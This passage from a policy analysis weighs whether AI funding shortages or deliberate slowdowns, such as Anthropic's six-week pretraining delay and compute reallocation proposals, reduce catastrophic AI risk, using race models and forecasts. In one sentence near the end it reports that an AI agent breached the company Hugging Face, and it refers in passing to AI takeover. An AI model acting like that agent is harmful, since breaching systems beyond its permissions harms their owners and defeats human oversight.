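In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance at:

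s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each one has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

| What each team knows | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 10 | Two teams, μ = 10 |
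|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 22% | 10% |

Fewer teams usually means less danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number.

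A merger forced by cost fits this model only partly, because the effect depends on which teams merge. When every team knows the others' capabilities, which is probably closest to today's race, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second-place team divided by e. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, and e is 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

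| What happens to the third team | Leader's margin | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps going | 0.3 | 70% |
| It closes | 0.3 | 70% |
| The leader buys it and rises to 1.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The second team buys it and rises to 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

Most developers that have left the frontier because of cost were well behind the leaders, and in this version of the model their departure has no effect.

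Scarce funding could also increase enmity (e). A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses will care more about winning than one with a financially secure parent company. If the number of teams (n) fell from four to two while e rose from 0.5 to 1, e × n would still be 2, so the first formula would give the same safety level as before.

The model has no dates or budgets. Its only penalty for safety is lost speed, so it can't represent a company that cuts safety staff to save money. In most cases the model supports having fewer teams, but it gives no reason to prefer a race that ends in 2032 to one that ends in 2029.

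Gan similarly finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of racing developers, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. But each developer's compute stays the same as the number changes, so the result applies when laboratories close, not when they pool their chips. Two survivors with larger training runs could move faster than the two developers Gan considers.

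The effect on risk also depends on how many developers slow down. When one of Gan's three developers almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of their compute that goes to it from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. When all three follow the same rule, the chance falls to 6 per cent. A funding shortage that hit only OpenAI would be more like the case in which one developer slows down.

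### Safety staff and donors in a downturn

Companies have cut safety-related staff when they needed to save money. In November 2022 Twitter, which had taken on heavy debt in Elon Musk's purchase, laid off about half its employees, including nearly all of a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Microsoft was also hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, so cost may not have been the main reason. Neither team worked on the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

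In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to study how to control AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said the team had struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI had plenty of access to investors' money at the time, so safety research can evidently lose out in a boom as well as in a downturn.

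It is hard to find a case from 2026 in which investors made a frontier developer cut safety research. But developers don't regularly publish their safety budgets, so outsiders could easily miss one.

Some safety work would probably survive budget cuts because customers pay for it. A bank won't use a model that leaks its data, and safeguards against misuse protect a developer from lawsuits. Safety research on systems that don't exist yet earns nothing this year, and it could be cut first because the programmes are usually small and have no product. Cutting it would not save much. If it takes 4 per cent of a $10 billion compute budget, eliminating it saves only $400 million, so a manager who needs to save $2 billion has to make other cuts as well.

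A developer that could no longer keep up might also take more risks to stay competitive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this, though an idealised race leaves out most of the pressures on a real company.

Independent safety research depends heavily on philanthropy, and much of the donors' wealth is in technology shares. Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that a fall in AI shares could therefore squeeze funding. Todd's examples were the foundation Good Ventures, which as far as Todd could tell still had investments in Meta, and donors with stakes in Anthropic. Todd thought donors' capital might halve, because other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time as AI shares. Todd expected the squeeze to be milder than the one that followed the cryptocurrency crash of 2022.

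After a crash, donors would have less money but more time to spend it, and Todd called the extra time a saving grace. If donors give $500 million a year and transformative AI is four years away, they will spend $2 billion before it arrives. If a crash halved their giving but delayed transformative AI by the couple of years Todd guessed, they would spend $1.5 billion. The delay would have to be four years to keep the total at $2 billion, and some research groups might close in the meantime.

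Donors could protect themselves by holding assets that do well when AI shares do badly. They would then have less to give if AI advanced quickly, which is when safety research might need the money most.

### Idle chips and cheaper models

A slowdown can make later progress faster. The AI Futures Project worries about this even for slowdowns it supports. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes compute that an international agreement keeps out of capability research as "dry tinder", because that compute could fuel a very fast advance if the agreement collapsed.

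A cash shortage should leave less spare computing capacity for a sudden jump in capability than an agreement that restricts research while companies keep building data centres. Suppose a developer's training compute stays flat for two years while the world's capacity triples every year. If money then returns and the developer rents nine times as much compute, the power law that Whitfill and colleagues fitted implies that its next model could complete tasks about 2.7 times as long. One training run would then deliver about ten months of progress at the old rate, when task length doubled every seven months. If investors stop paying for new data centres and world capacity only doubles over those two years, the jump is about three months of progress.

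Unused ideas could make the jump larger, because a developer coming out of a slump might have many methods it had lacked the chips to test at scale. Still, an overhang cancels only part of the delay. The overhang is a serious problem if the later, faster stage is much more dangerous than the earlier one.

Misuse depends less on the frontier. In the flat-budget example, the cost of matching a $1 billion model fell to about $57 million after two years, and a chip glut that halved rental prices would cut it to about $28 million. Few criminals would train a model at either price, but many more companies could train one and let anyone download it. Those companies couldn't enforce safeguards on the downloaded copies.

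If the leading developers slowed down, new dangerous capabilities would first appear later. But if a follower kept its pace, defenders would have less time between a capability's first appearance and its spread. For example, if a leader 12 months ahead were set back six months by a shortage of money, the follower would reach the same capability only six months after the leader. A careful leader might use that gap to restrict access while software companies fix the flaws its model has found. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. If so, delaying the best systems would also delay some of the best tools for defence.

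The gap might shrink by less than six months, because slower leaders would also leave followers less to copy or steal, an argument the AI Futures Project makes about Chinese developers.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as intended). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

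Money was clearly not the reason Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks, since it had raised about $118 billion that month. But outsiders can't easily tell how much it gave up by pausing. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Another wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

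The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its model of AI progress, in which more capable AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. The forecasters change one part of the process, such as when a new AI model becomes available for research, and compare when later capabilities arrive with and without the change. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so the forecasters report medians.

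In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that, by this method, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving algorithms during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

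Anthropic's experimental waiting period matters more in the same model than the one-time pretraining delay, because its delays add up with each new AI model. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better capabilities. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

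Longer waits still have limited effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little while they wait because they can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

A cash shortage could easily slow capability more than Anthropic's pretraining delay did, because it would take away some of the chips that researchers use for experiments. The advantage of the chosen delay was that Anthropic kept its staff and chips and could use the time to improve security before training the model that thieves would want to steal. A company short of cash may have to lay off the people who would do that work.

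*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a larger deliberate slowdown, in which developers move compute from capability research to customers and safety. The first two columns below show the paper's illustrative example, with rounded figures. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which financial pressure cuts capability research by the same amount and other research in proportion, and the developer sells all the freed compute to customers.

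| Use of compute | Before | Chosen reallocation | Financial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 67% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% | 1% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

A financially driven slowdown and a chosen reallocation cut capability research by the same amount, and the developer earns more from customers in both cases. But the chosen reallocation leaves about nine times as much compute for other research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven acceleration of AI research by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to agree on more durable limits.

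People who choose a slowdown can also choose when it happens. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down most in the late stages, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. But investors may withdraw their money at any stage, and this could take a couple of years to affect computing power.

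That lag could matter a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI systems that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, a spending cut in early 2027 might have most of its effect on computing power after the most dangerous stage has begun. If that stage is still five years away, the lag matters much less.

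A deliberate slowdown is also easier to reverse than a financially driven one. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. If the lead became too small, a government could let companies speed up again, but a company that had run out of money would have to raise more first.

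Developers can waste the time they gain by choosing to slow down. After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in the late summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use such time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

### Whether a crash would help regulation

The campaigner Remmelt Ellen argues that the period after an AI crash would be the best opportunity to win enforceable limits, apart from a near-catastrophe that frightened people. Companies would have less money for lobbying, their executives would be distracted and the press would have turned against them. Artists, environmentalists, exploited workers and people worried about disinformation already want restrictions for their own reasons. Ellen expects a coalition of these groups to win limits on compute and data scraping, along with stronger worker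 protection and product liability.

Ellen concedes that a crash would make it harder to regulate the risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, because the public would doubt that such AI was possible. That is a large concession for anyone mainly worried about losing control of AI. Rules on data and liability could still slow developers, but they wouldn't require a company to test whether its next model was safe to train.

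Leicht expects a downturn to damage AI policy. Experts have won attention by predicting faster progress than politicians expected, and a crash would appear to prove them wrong. Safety policy would suffer because warnings of catastrophe depend on the same predictions. Programmes that support the AI industry would lose credibility too, and populist politicians would find it easier to dismiss all serious claims about AI.

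He advises people who tied their reputations to rapid progress to keep quiet until the conversation picks up again. He also thinks a small crash might help by separating safety policy from the success or failure of the latest product. Politicians judge AI largely by the products they can see, although some of the most serious risks come from models that companies use only internally.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different laws in mind. A crash could help Ellen's coalition pass rules that don't depend on forecasts of AI's abilities, while weakening Leicht's case for rules that do.

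Events in 2026 mostly support Leicht on the second kind of rule. Support for limiting the pace of AI grew while investment was at a record and capabilities were improving quickly, and security incidents added to it. Sam Altman said that an AI agent's breach of the company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later suggested that society might need a slower pace to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Public worry based on incidents like this might survive a fall in share prices better than worry based on forecasts, so a crash might do less damage to that support now than when Leicht was writing in 2025.

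Politics hasn't produced binding limits during the boom either. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September and committed to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't address speed. Ellen can fairly reply that rich companies have so far agreed to very little that would make them lose their lead.

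### When the leader matters more than the date

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an argument for why a careful company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the risk of a bad outcome is 20 per cent if the careful company gets to advanced AI first and 40 per cent if a competitor does. A financially driven delay that reduced each risk by a quarter would lower them to 15 and 30 per cent. But if the delay also let the competitor overtake the careful company, the risk would rise from 20 to 30 per cent. The delay would have to halve the competitor's risk to make up for the change of leader.

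That result depends on a large difference in risk between the two companies. If their risks were 20 and 22 per cent, the same delay would reduce risk whichever company won. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If they are right that no company is close to knowing how to build superintelligence safely, when it is built matters more than which company is ahead.

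The careful company also needs a large enough lead to act differently from the others. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company one month ahead can't spend six months checking its model without losing first place. A shortage of funding might widen the company's lead by weakening its competitors, or remove it by weakening the company itself.

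How much a slowdown helps also depends on where the important safety decisions happen. If the dangerous stage lasts only a few months and takes place mostly inside one company, that company's choices about testing, security and access could matter more than an extra year beforehand. The extra year would help more if safety depends on laws, better network defences and research that many groups share. Strict regulation would also make it less important which developer leads, because every developer would have to meet the same standard.

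A careful company that takes the lead can accelerate the field. Amodei admits this about Anthropic, but says the company can raise the industry's safety standards more effectively when it leads. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place.

A shortage of money could change which company leads in AI, but investors would not choose the new leader for its safety record. In late 2026, a shortage would probably hurt OpenAI before Anthropic or Alphabet, which might reassure people who trust those two more. But the same shortage a year earlier, before Anthropic's revenue took off, could have favoured a different company.
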